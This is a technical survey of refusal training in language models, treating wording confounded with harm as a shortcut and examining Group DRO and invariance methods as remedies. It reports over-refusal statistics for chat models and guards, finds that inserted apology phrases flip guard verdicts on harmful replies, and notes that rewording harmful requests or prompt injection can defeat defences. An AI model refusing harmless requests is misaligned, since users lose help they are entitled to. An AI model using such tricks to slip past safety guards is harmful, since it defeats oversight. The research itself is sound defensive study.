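# Group-Robust Training Objectives for Refusal Learning When Wording Is Confounded with Harm

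## Refusal training, average loss and the four groups of requests

Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. In the examples it learns from, harmful requests tend to contain certain words. Requests for help with violence often include "kill" or "bomb", for example, while requests for recipes rarely do. A model can therefore learn to refuse based on these words rather than on whether the request is harmful. It then refuses to help a programmer kill a frozen process, but helps someone who describes a crime in polite, ordinary language.

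Failures of this kind predate chat models, and researchers in image recognition and text classification have worked on them for years. Some of their remedies change the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss on the group of examples where the model currently does worst. Invariance penalties raise the loss when a model behaves differently across phrasings or sources of data. Both depart from the ordinary objective, the average loss over all examples, because a low average can hide poor performance on some groups.

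### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful prompts with refusals and ordinary prompts with answers, then train the model to make those replies more probable. For a prompt x with the target reply y₁ … yₙ, the loss is −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), so each token (a word or piece of a word) adds more to the loss the lower the probability the model gave it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that a training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. Since a few examples can determine which prompts a model refuses, it matters a good deal what those examples have in common besides being harmful.

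Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective with a weight α between 0 and 1:

loss = α · (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless prompts with answers)

A larger α makes the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around refusals, but somewhat less reliable on everything else. The same weighting also applies to two other methods in the study. In prefilled fine-tuning, the target reply opens with a few compliant words and then turns into a refusal, so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a rule-based check scores them, and training raises the expected score while a penalty keeps the model close to a reference version.

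Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared one such method, ORPO, with supervised fine-tuning on three open models. On Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning cut the rate of successful attacks on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, from 65.5% to 34.3%, but raised refusals on 250 harmless but risky-sounding prompts from the XSTest benchmark from 6.0% to 59.6%. ORPO did better on both, with an attack success rate of 1.2% and a refusal rate of 34.4%, though it used a different selection of prompts because it needs pairs. On Gemma-2-9B, supervised fine-tuning on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe led to refusals on 0.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 36.0% for plain supervised fine-tuning, and also let fewer attacks through. So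 a change in training method can reduce both kinds of error at once, rather than trading one for the other.

Models are also no longer limited to refusing or complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward equal to helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe reply gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, while a partial answer or a refusal with useful alternatives can score highly. Classifying replies as either refusals or compliance is still a workable simplification for counting errors, and most benchmarks do it.

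All of these objectives are averages (or expectations) over the training prompts. The weight α can make harmful prompts count more than harmless ones, but within each class a rare kind of prompt influences the objective only in proportion to its frequency.

### Safety guards

Chat models are often paired with a safety guard, a separate classifier that labels requests, replies or both as harmful or harmless. The surrounding system blocks what the guard flags. Developers typically train guards by supervised fine-tuning on labelled prompt-response pairs (Feng, Zang and colleagues, *When Refusal Looks Safe*, 2026). OpenAI uses system-level classifiers in addition to the refusals it trains into the model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations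 must apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A user whose request is refused cannot always tell which component refused it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier version, Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false positives. Anthropic made that change to the safeguards around the model. Guards can also misjudge prompts because of their wording. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) lists harmless prompts that a guard flagged over "charge", "punish" and "burn it down", although some of the other apparent false positives there look more like doubtful labels in the benchmark.

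Researchers developed group-robust training on classifiers that give one label per input. Guards also give one label per input, so results for those classifiers apply to them fairly directly. Applying the results to chat models requires further argument, because a chat model's loss is spread over all the tokens of a reply and the decision to refuse is only one part of what it measures.

### Average loss and worst-group error

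The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM), here average-loss training. Given n examples, it looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the mean loss:

(1/n) · Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

This formula does not distinguish predictions that are right for a good reason from predictions that are right by luck. A spurious correlation is a feature that occurs with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Feng and colleagues found one in a popular training set for guards, where every refusal of a harmful prompt is labeled "unharmful". Adding an apology to the start of harmful replies changed the verdict of a guard trained on that set for more than a third of them.

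In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" to mean a decision rule that exploits such a feature. Their best-known example is an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass but fails on cows at the beach. They stress that an ordinary held-out test cannot expose the shortcut if the test images come from the same mix as the training images, because most of the cows stand on grass there too.

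The failure is visible only when the data are split into groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines a group as the set of examples that share both a label and a value of the suspect attribute. Worst-group error is the highest error rate in any group. One of the paper's tests uses MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The data have a lexical confound, meaning wording that predicts the label without justifying it, because the crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody". Two values of the attribute (negation or none) and three labels make six groups. The smallest, pairs where the second sentence follows and contains a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. A language model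 fine-tuned on the average loss reached 82.5% accuracy overall and 65.7% in its worst group. In a test on bird photographs, where the background was the confound, the corresponding accuracies were 97.3% and 60.0%.

### A thousand requests

The same construction works for refusals. An invented training set contains 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. Wording here is alarming if it consists of words that occur mostly in harmful requests, regardless of what the request means, and plain otherwise. The harm label and the wording together divide the requests into four groups.

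A model might learn either of two rules. The word rule refuses exactly when the wording is alarming. The meaning rule decides by the request's purpose. Purpose is harder to identify than wording, so this example assumes that the meaning rule gets 10% of every group wrong.

| Group | Requests | Example | Errors, word rule | Errors, meaning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 450 | "How do I kill my neighbour and get away with it?" | 0 | 45 |
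| Harmful, plain wording | 50 | "How can I read my partner's messages without her noticing?" | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 25 | "How do I kill a frozen process?" | 25 | 2.5 |
| Harmless, plain wording | 475 | "How long should I boil an egg?" | 0 | 47.5 |
| All requests | 1,000 | | 75 (7.5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Worst group | | | 100% | 10% |

(The half errors are expected values.) The word rule has the lower average error, 7.5% against 10%, so a developer who tested both rules on fresh requests from the same mix would ship it. But the word rule gets every request in its worst group wrong.

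The word rule's average error is the share of requests in which wording and harm disagree. The meaning rule would have a lower average error if that share rose above 10% or if the meaning rule's error fell below 7.5%. A more capable model that identifies intentions more accurately therefore benefits less from using the word rule, even under ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues show that a model's loss on its worst group equals the highest average loss it can have under any mixture of the groups, and the same holds for error rates. Suppose system administrators adopt the model, and half of their requests are harmless questions about killing processes and attacking their own test servers. The word rule would then err at least half the time, while the meaning rule would still err 10% of the time, as it would under any mixture of the four groups.

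### Over-refusal and under-refusal

The two small groups correspond to two familiar complaints. Refusing the question about the frozen process is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. Helping with the partner's messages is under-refusal, compliance with a harmful request. Definitions of over-refusal vary a little. In the grading instructions of *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), the term applies only to benign queries that sound harmful, which are nearly the same as the group of harmless requests with alarming wording. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, count the refusal of any benign prompt as over-refusal.

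Al Hasan and Biswas measured both errors in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of benign prompts and gave unsafe replies to 29.71% of toxic ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the benign prompts and still gave unsafe replies to 11.70% of the toxic ones. A model that refuses often can still be unsafe, and the word rule is one thing that can make a model commit both errors.

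In the example, the problem with the word rule appears only when errors are split by both harm and wording, and someone has to supply the information about wording. Reporting the over-refusal and under-refusal rates separately is not enough. Over all 500 harmless requests, the word rule's over-refusal rate is 25/500, or 5%, and the meaning rule's is 10%. Over all 500 harmful requests, both rules have an under-refusal rate of 10%. Changing the weight α does not help either, because the weighted error is α · 10% + (1 − α) · 5% for the word rule and 10% for the meaning rule at every α. The two rules tie at α = 1, and the word rule has the lower error at every smaller α.

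The awkward groups are smaller in some real training datasets than in others, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) says that many synthetic safety datasets contain too few harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. Over-refusal is also not inevitable in chat models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, tested without its production classifiers, refused none of a set of sensitive but harmless requests, so no group in that test set was over-refused. The model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests. With the system prompt of the company's own chat product, it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests and gave harmless replies to 99.53% of the harmful ones. Most of the shortfall on harmful requests against the previous model, Claude Opus 5, came from one domain, illegal substances. For a model like this one, a hidden weak group is more likely to involve under-refusal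 of particular kinds of request.

The example treats the two rules as alternatives, but a large network can follow the word rule for most requests and memorize the 75 exceptions. Its training error is then zero in all four groups, yet it still refuses a new question about a frozen process. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, average-loss training similarly reached at least 99.9% training accuracy in every group but did badly on new examples from the worst one. An objective that targets the worst group's loss has little left to reduce once every group's training loss is close to zero.

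No published study appears to have used Group DRO to train a chat model's refusals, with groups defined by harm and wording. To judge whether a different objective would make a model trained on the same thousand requests follow the meaning rule, we therefore have to rely on evidence from guard models, other text classifiers and experiments that change the data.

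## When wording is a confound, and how far safety training relies on it

The thousand-request example rests on the assumption that "kill", in a question about a frozen process, is only wording. This is harder to decide for other words, but both kinds of remedy depend on the decision. Group DRO requires groups that separate wording from harm, and an invariance penalty requires someone to judge which differences in behaviour should be penalized.

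### A counterfactual test

A feature of a request is mere wording if changing it, without changing what the person wants or the harm an answer could do, leaves the right response the same. If such a feature also predicts the harm label in the training data, it is a lexical confound.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this sort of test into a formal requirement on models. Let Z stand for something that should not influence a prediction, such as whether a request has alarming wording. Let X(z) be the text that the user would have written if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that the predictor f gives the same output for every version of the text:

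f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A model is invariant to Z, here the wording of a request, if changing Z alone never changes its verdict (apart from cases that have probability zero). Such a model gives the same verdict on "How do I kill a frozen process?" and "How do I stop a frozen process?". This definition only describes the model's behaviour, so someone who understands the task has to judge whether the right response should depend on Z.

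In "How do I kill a Python process?", the choice of verb is a confound because replacing "kill" with "stop" leaves the right response unchanged. Replacing "process" with "person" is not a valid test of wording, because it changes the harm as well as the right response. Replacing "kill" with "thank" in "How do I kill my neighbour?" also changes the harm. The confound is therefore the choice between "kill" and a milder word for the same act, not the word "kill" itself, which often names the harmful act.

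The name of a dangerous chemical is mostly evidence about whether a request is harmful. Only the choice between two names for the same substance counts as wording. "How is sarin made?" is a request about a nerve agent, and replacing "sarin" with "aspirin" makes it harmless. But the name alone doesn't determine whether a request is harmful, since "Which treaty bans sarin?" is also harmless.

Adding "Could you please help me" to a request for a burglary plan does not change how harmful the request is, so politeness is a confound when most polite requests in the training data are harmless. A stated reason often comes in the same sentence as a polite phrase, but it can change the likely harm. For example, the claim "I'm a locksmith" makes a harmless purpose somewhat more likely, so a rewording that adds it does not keep the harm fixed.

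Dialect also passes the test, since the same request in another variety of English deserves the same response. But the test is difficult to run, because a word can be an insult in one dialect and friendly in another. Whoever rewrites the request has to know both dialects well enough to keep its meaning.

### Words that matter without settling the answer

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) took a much stricter view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. If y is the label and xᵢ marks the presence of a word, p(y | xᵢ) should be the same for every label. In their example, "amazing" correlates with praise in film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and judges the sentence as a whole. They accept that the correlation is useful if the only goal is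 to classify reviews accurately, but they object that a high score is then weak evidence that the system understands language.

They also modelled how such correlations arise. Suppose a word occurs equally often with both labels, but a person is collecting examples selectively. When an example with the word has the unexpected label, the collector discards it with probability r and draws again. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with the expected label is 1/(2 − r). In the thousand requests, 450 of the 475 with alarming wording are harmful, a share of 18/19. This corresponds to r = 17/18, as if the collector had discarded 17 of every 18 harmless requests with alarming wording. More data from the same collector would not change the share.

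This criterion catches too many words to be a good way of choosing which ones to worry about. For two labels, the statistical test that Gardner and colleagues propose flags a word that occurs n times if the fraction of its occurrences with one label exceeds one half by more than z/(2√n), where z sets the strictness. For a word with 10,000 occurrences and z = 4, any excess above two percentage points is enough. In SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs with three labels, two of the words that the corresponding test flagged most strongly were "for" and "to", which would not be useful for grouping requests.

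*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) showed that a word can correlate with the label without affecting it, and can affect the label without correlating with it. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts praise, but swapping the dish doesn't change a sentence's sentiment. In sentences such as "the pizza is delicious" and "the pizza isn't disgusting", changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the sentiment, but neither predicts it alone if negation appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Counting words in harmful requests can therefore produce a list of possible confounds, but identifying the actual confounds requires knowledge of the task.

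Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, classified features, such as words, by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change, in examples that have both the word and the label, if another word that fits replaces it. The probability of sufficiency is how likely the label is to appear, in examples that have neither, if the word is added. They define a feature with low sufficiency as spurious, but it may still be necessary. For example, a director's name in a film review is low on both, so it is irrelevant, while "not" is insufficient but often necessary.

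By this standard, "please" is irrelevant, while "kill" and "sarin" are necessary to many of the harmful requests that contain them. The replacement can be any word that fits, not just a synonym, so "kill" counts as necessary even though swapping it for "murder" makes no difference. Negation words, the confound in the MultiNLI experiment described earlier, are also necessary features. A method that does well in that experiment can handle words that matter in context, which is close to what refusal training needs.

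Whether a feature is irrelevant or necessary can affect how well a model generalizes, even when the feature doesn't predict the label in training. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa-large, on MultiNLI examples that they had balanced so that a chosen feature no longer predicted the label. They trained on examples with one value of the feature and tested on examples with the other. Accuracy hardly differed when the feature was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence, which is irrelevant. But models trained only on pairs of sentences with high word overlap, a necessary feature, did poorly on low-overlap pairs. Low-overlap pairs often require different knowledge, such as that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

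Something similar probably holds for the four groups of requests. To answer the question about the frozen process, a model has to know that a process is a program, and it won't learn that from questions about boiled eggs. Some groups may therefore remain harder than others even if balancing them removes the correlation between wording and harm.

In another experiment, the same researchers erased each feature from the model's internal representation by repeated linear projection. Erasing punctuation did little harm. Erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the minority group, because the model needed overlap in combination with other features. A refusal model that could not tell "sarin" from "aspirin" would have the same problem.

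### Checking invariance in ordinary data

Ordinary data contain each request in only one wording, so nobody can use them to check counterfactual invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues worked out the pattern an invariant model's verdicts would follow in such data, which depends on the data's causal structure. If a user has a purpose first and then writes the text, an invariant model refuses harmful requests equally often in alarming and plain wording, and its refusal rate for harmless requests also doesn't depend on the wording.

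One could object that the text comes before the label, since annotators read the text first. (Eisenstein calls the question of direction "somewhat vexed".) The same condition still applies if the link between wording and harm comes only from how someone selected the examples, as in the picky-collector model, and if the association is purely spurious. An association is purely spurious if, once the wording attribute is known, the part of the text that the attribute does not affect contains all the text's information about the label.

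A different condition applies if the text comes before the label and an unobserved cause affects both wording and label. An invariant model then refuses alarmingly and plainly worded requests at the same overall rate. Imposing this condition on the thousand requests would be a mistake, because harmful requests are much more common among those with alarming wording (450 of 475) than among those with plain wording (50 of 525). A perfect model would refuse 94.7% of the first group and 9.5% of the second, so equalizing the rates would force it to make errors.

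Equal rates within each label also do not guarantee invariance. The meaning rule gets 10% of every group wrong, so it satisfies the condition exactly, but it could still refuse a question in one phrasing and answer it in another, as long as such reversals cancel out. Detecting these reversals requires comparing responses to pairs of phrasings of the same question.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test for over-refusal in chat models. The researchers wrote by hand 250 harmless questions whose vocabulary resembles that of harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types, such as figures of speech, definitions and video games. They also made 200 harmful contrasts with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Three of the researchers classified the models' replies by hand.

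The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without Meta's original system prompt, the same model fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions and refused all but one of the harmful ones.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. Some replies fit this explanation very well. When asked for good ways of killing time at the airport, Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities and then listed ways to pass the time. It had evidently processed the phrase correctly and refused anyway. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to change the training objective, because the model already has the information that the objective should make it use. GPT-4's refusals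 fit less well. Most were responses to questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, and GPT-4 fully refused 52% of such questions. The trigger there seems to be the kind of information requested rather than any alarming word.

The contrast pairs in XSTest keep the alarming word and change whether the request is harmful, so they show whether the word is enough to cause a refusal. They do not include the same harmless question in plain wording. A refusal rate on XSTest is therefore an error rate for one group, harmless requests with alarming wording, and does not by itself show how many of the refusals the wording caused.

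*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harmless prompts that look harmful. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one into five that should look harmful but be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten prompts were harmless. This gave 80,000 prompts in ten categories. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused, and the benchmark includes 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. On the full set, an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of the prompts and Claude 2.1 refused 73%.

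Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing the toxic prompts and refusing the hard harmless ones was 0.89. Al Hasan and Biswas, however, found almost no correlation between over-refusal and under-refusal. The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement, because the hard subset consists of borderline cases, where a generally cautious model will refuse more prompts of both kinds.

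Some of those borderline cases may also have the wrong label. In a comparison with expert judgments, the three-model vote passed 16% of the harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the candidates were harmful, which they consider higher than the true share, 1.8% of the prompts that passed would be harmful. That would be about 1,450 prompts in a set of 80,000, more than the entire hard subset. These harmful prompts are likely to be among those that several leading models refuse, so some of the measured over-refusals could be correct refusals.

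### Keywords in safety guards

For guards there is more direct evidence about individual words. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked the words in the training data of WildGuard, an open guard, by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The value is high for a word w that is both frequent and unusually common with label y. Words typical of questions scored highest for harmless prompts because the harmful prompts were more often commands. The researchers then made strings of words picked at random from the 100 most associated with harm. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged these meaningless strings more often as they grew longer, which did not happen with strings of randomly chosen words. Feng and colleagues point out that adding more harm-associated words may add real evidence of harm, and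 it is debatable whether a guard should pass a string of a hundred of them.

Results on complete prompts are easier to interpret. When WildGuard flagged a prompt as harmful, it was correct 98.4% of the time on XSTest and 39.9% of the time on OR-Bench, although this measure, precision, also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each test. The two benchmarks differ in vocabulary. In XSTest's harmless prompts, 29.4% of the words were associated with harmless prompts in WildGuard's training data, and 13.2% were associated with harm. In OR-Bench's harmless prompts, the figures were 14.6% and 29.8%. Because every XSTest prompt is phrased as a question, its harmless prompts, which were designed to look alarming, look rather ordinary compared with WildGuard's training data.

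But WildGuard cannot be relying on question words alone, because it caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, which are also questions. The harder prompts of OR-Bench may also demand more understanding. Joshi and colleagues saw this with word overlap. One fine-tuned model got 93.6% of the misleading examples right in one test set and 56.2% in another, where the examples also involved grammar that was rare in the training data.

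Tasawong and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of words without retraining. They shuffled each prompt's words, took the guard's score for the shuffled text as an estimate of what the words contribute regardless of meaning, and subtracted it from the original score. Subtracting the full contribution of harm-associated words raised WildGuard's average precision over six benchmarks from 69.2% to 75.0%. But it lowered recall, the share of harmful prompts that the guard caught, from 93.6% to 86.3%, so the guard missed more than twice as many harmful prompts. Partial subtraction gave the best balance, but it raised F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, only from 79.6 to 80.8. Subtracting the contribution of words associated with harmless prompts raised recall and lowered precision. WildGuard evidently relies too much on these words in some prompts, but they also help it reach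 correct verdicts on many others.

### Defences against prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model processes, such as a web page, to take over its behaviour. Developers defend against it by fine-tuning models on harmless and malicious examples, much as they do in refusal training. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral models.

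A test for reliance on words used 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. Llama 3 refused 8 of them undefended, 14 with StruQ and 18 with SecAlign. Mistral refused 3 undefended, 17 with StruQ and 0 with SecAlign. These effects are modest and inconsistent, come from a small sample, and are much smaller than the increase of "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract.

That figure comes from LakeraGuard, a separate filter, which flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of the 113 prompts with attack-related words. But the two sets differ in more than those words. After the words were removed from the 113 prompts, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%, so the words account for about 11 percentage points. For another filter, ProtectAIv2, the same removal lowered the rate from 53.9% to 23.8%. This ablation comes closest to the counterfactual test because it compares versions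 of the same prompts.

The largest effect came from a question's position in the prompt, not its vocabulary. Li and colleagues put two unrelated harmless exam questions into one prompt. Llama 3 with the StruQ defence refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 4% without it. They attribute this to training data in which attacks tend to come late in the prompt. Grouping such data by vocabulary alone would not address this shortcut.

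When a model relies on surface features, rewording a harmful request can also make the model less likely to refuse it, as *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) found for models with defences of this kind.

### Refusals in guard training data

The clearest link between a skewed dataset and a learned shortcut comes from a study by Feng and colleagues, which concerns the wording of responses rather than requests. They audited WildGuardMix, the popular training set mentioned earlier, which was used to train WildGuard. It contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". Each label is reasonable on its own, because a plain refusal does no harm, but the dataset lacks harmful responses that contain a refusal. A second dataset, GR-Train, has 19,750 refusals of harmful prompts, of which 114 are labeled "harmful".

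The researchers tested what guards had learned from this by inserting refusal phrases into 282 harmful responses and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. As a control, they inserted sentences that were not refusals. The table gives the share of responses for which at least one of three insertions changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

| Guard | Training data | Failures with a refusal phrase | Failures with a control sentence |
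|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2 with reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |

A refusal by itself hardly affects the output of the two guards whose training data derive from Aegis2, a third dataset. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, many of which offer other help, explain the risks or steer the conversation elsewhere, so refusal phrases are less typical of its safe responses. This suggests that broader data prevent the shortcut, but the comparison is not controlled, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training.

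The zero in the audit is the most important number for group-robust training. It means that if harm and the presence of a refusal define the groups, one group in this part of WildGuardMix is empty. An objective that gives more weight to the worst group cannot do so for a group with no examples, so someone would have to write them first.

Feng and colleagues also weakened the shortcut after training by finding the internal components most responsible for it and switching them off. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 on unmodified responses barely changed (75.3 before, 75.0 after). By contrast, removing the influence of harm-associated words substantially reduced WildGuard's recall. The results probably differ because a word like "kill" is some evidence that a request is harmful, while a refusal phrase is almost useless for judging whether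 the rest of a response is harmful.

### Newer, larger and reasoning models

The kind of over-refusal that XSTest measures has become rare in leading chat models. In 2024, Cui and colleagues considered XSTest too easy because Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its harmless questions. On their own benchmark, newer models typically refused less than their predecessors. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. However, on cybersecurity cases in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused malicious ones much more reliably.

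The classifiers around a model can block far more than the model itself refuses. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, were passed from Fable 5 to an older model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. Blocking almost a whole subject looks more like the result of a deliberately low threshold than of confusion over wording. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for the later Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cybersecurity abilities, and that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. A high rate of over-refusal can thus result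 from policy, in which case a different training objective would not remove it.

Safety training still readily makes small open models refuse XSTest's harmless questions, as in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, attribute such refusals to the link between alarming verbs and refusals in the training data. They traced how models distribute attention, the weight they give each earlier token when producing the next. Models gave less attention to the noun that names the target, such as "process", in harmless prompts with alarming wording than in ordinary harmless prompts or harmful ones. Increasing attention to the noun did not fix the refusals. Damping a small set of attention heads (components that each move information between tokens) and also correcting the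 model's output probabilities did reduce them.

Larger models do not reliably do better. Cui and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how well it balanced the two kinds of error. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, after one recipe for safety fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 0.34 on OR-Bench, where higher means less over-refusal, and the 1.5-billion version scored 0.72. The larger model was also much safer on harmful prompts (0.95 against 0.72), so it may have learned to refuse more. Larger guards did do better in the three families that Feng and colleagues tested at two sizes. Inserted refusals misled the smaller version more often, by 6 to 7 percentage points on average.

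Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on what the model learned to reason about. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, training on replies that first consider whether a request is safe nearly eliminated Gemma-2-9B's refusals on XSTest. Both GuardReasoner models in the table also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but refusal phrases still misled them in 16% to 22% of cases.

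## Minimizing the loss of the worst group

In the thousand requests, the two groups that the word rule gets wrong make up only 7.5% of the data, so they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO removes this dependence on size. If L_g(θ) is the average loss of a model with parameters θ on group g, the objective is to make the largest group loss as small as possible:

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

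Training requires a group annotation for every example. The model never receives the annotation, so it can respond to new requests whose group is unknown.

### The algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues turn the maximum into a weighted sum. Each group gets a weight q_g, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1:

minimize over θ: max over q of Σ q_g · L_g(θ)

The sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, so both formulas give the same value. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

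1. Pick a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η · ℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on θ, scaled by the group's new weight.

In practice each step uses a small batch instead of a single example. A group with high losses gradually gains weight, and its examples then change the parameters more. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) had used an algorithm that moves the weight straight to the groups with the highest average loss so far, but it was unstable in some settings. With the gradual update, the worst-group loss approaches its lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T over T steps, provided the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with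 no false minima). This guarantee does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

### One update on the thousand requests

Suppose the model currently follows the word rule, and we use its error rate in each group as the loss. (Real training uses the log loss, because error rates change in jumps and give no useful gradient.) The weights start at 0.25 and the step size is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, we update all four groups at once.

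The two small groups have a loss of 1, so their weights grow by a factor of exp(1), or 2.72, to 0.68. The two large groups have a loss of 0 and stay at 0.25. Dividing each weight by the sum of all four, 1.86, gives 0.37 for each small group and 0.13 for each large one.

| Group | Share of the data | Loss, word rule | Weight after one update | Weight after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 45% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
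| Harmful, plain wording | 5% | 1 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 2.5% | 1 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Harmless, plain wording | 47.5% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The word rule's weighted loss is 0.50 at the start and 0.73 after one update. The meaning rule's weighted loss is 0.10 whatever the weights, so the objective now favours it by a wide margin. The step size here is 1, which makes the change easy to see. With a step size of 0.01, the same update would raise each small group's weight only to 0.251.

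In this example, the equal starting weights alone, which balanced sampling also provides, are enough to make the meaning rule the better one. How much the adaptive weights add in general is debatable. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove under weak conditions that any local minimum of the worst-group objective is also a point of zero slope for some fixed weighted average of the group losses. They conclude that in practice such an algorithm works much like minimizing a well-chosen weighted average. Sagawa and colleagues stress that a point of zero slope need not be a minimum, and construct a small non-convex example in which no fixed weights lead to the robust solution. Even where good fixed weights exist, nobody knows them in advance, and the algorithm at least provides a way to look for them.

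### Why a perfect fit leaves nothing to correct

Once a large network has memorized the 75 requests that break the word rule, its loss is close to zero in all four groups. The exponential factor in the weight update is then close to 1, so the group weights barely change, and the gradients they scale are also close to zero.

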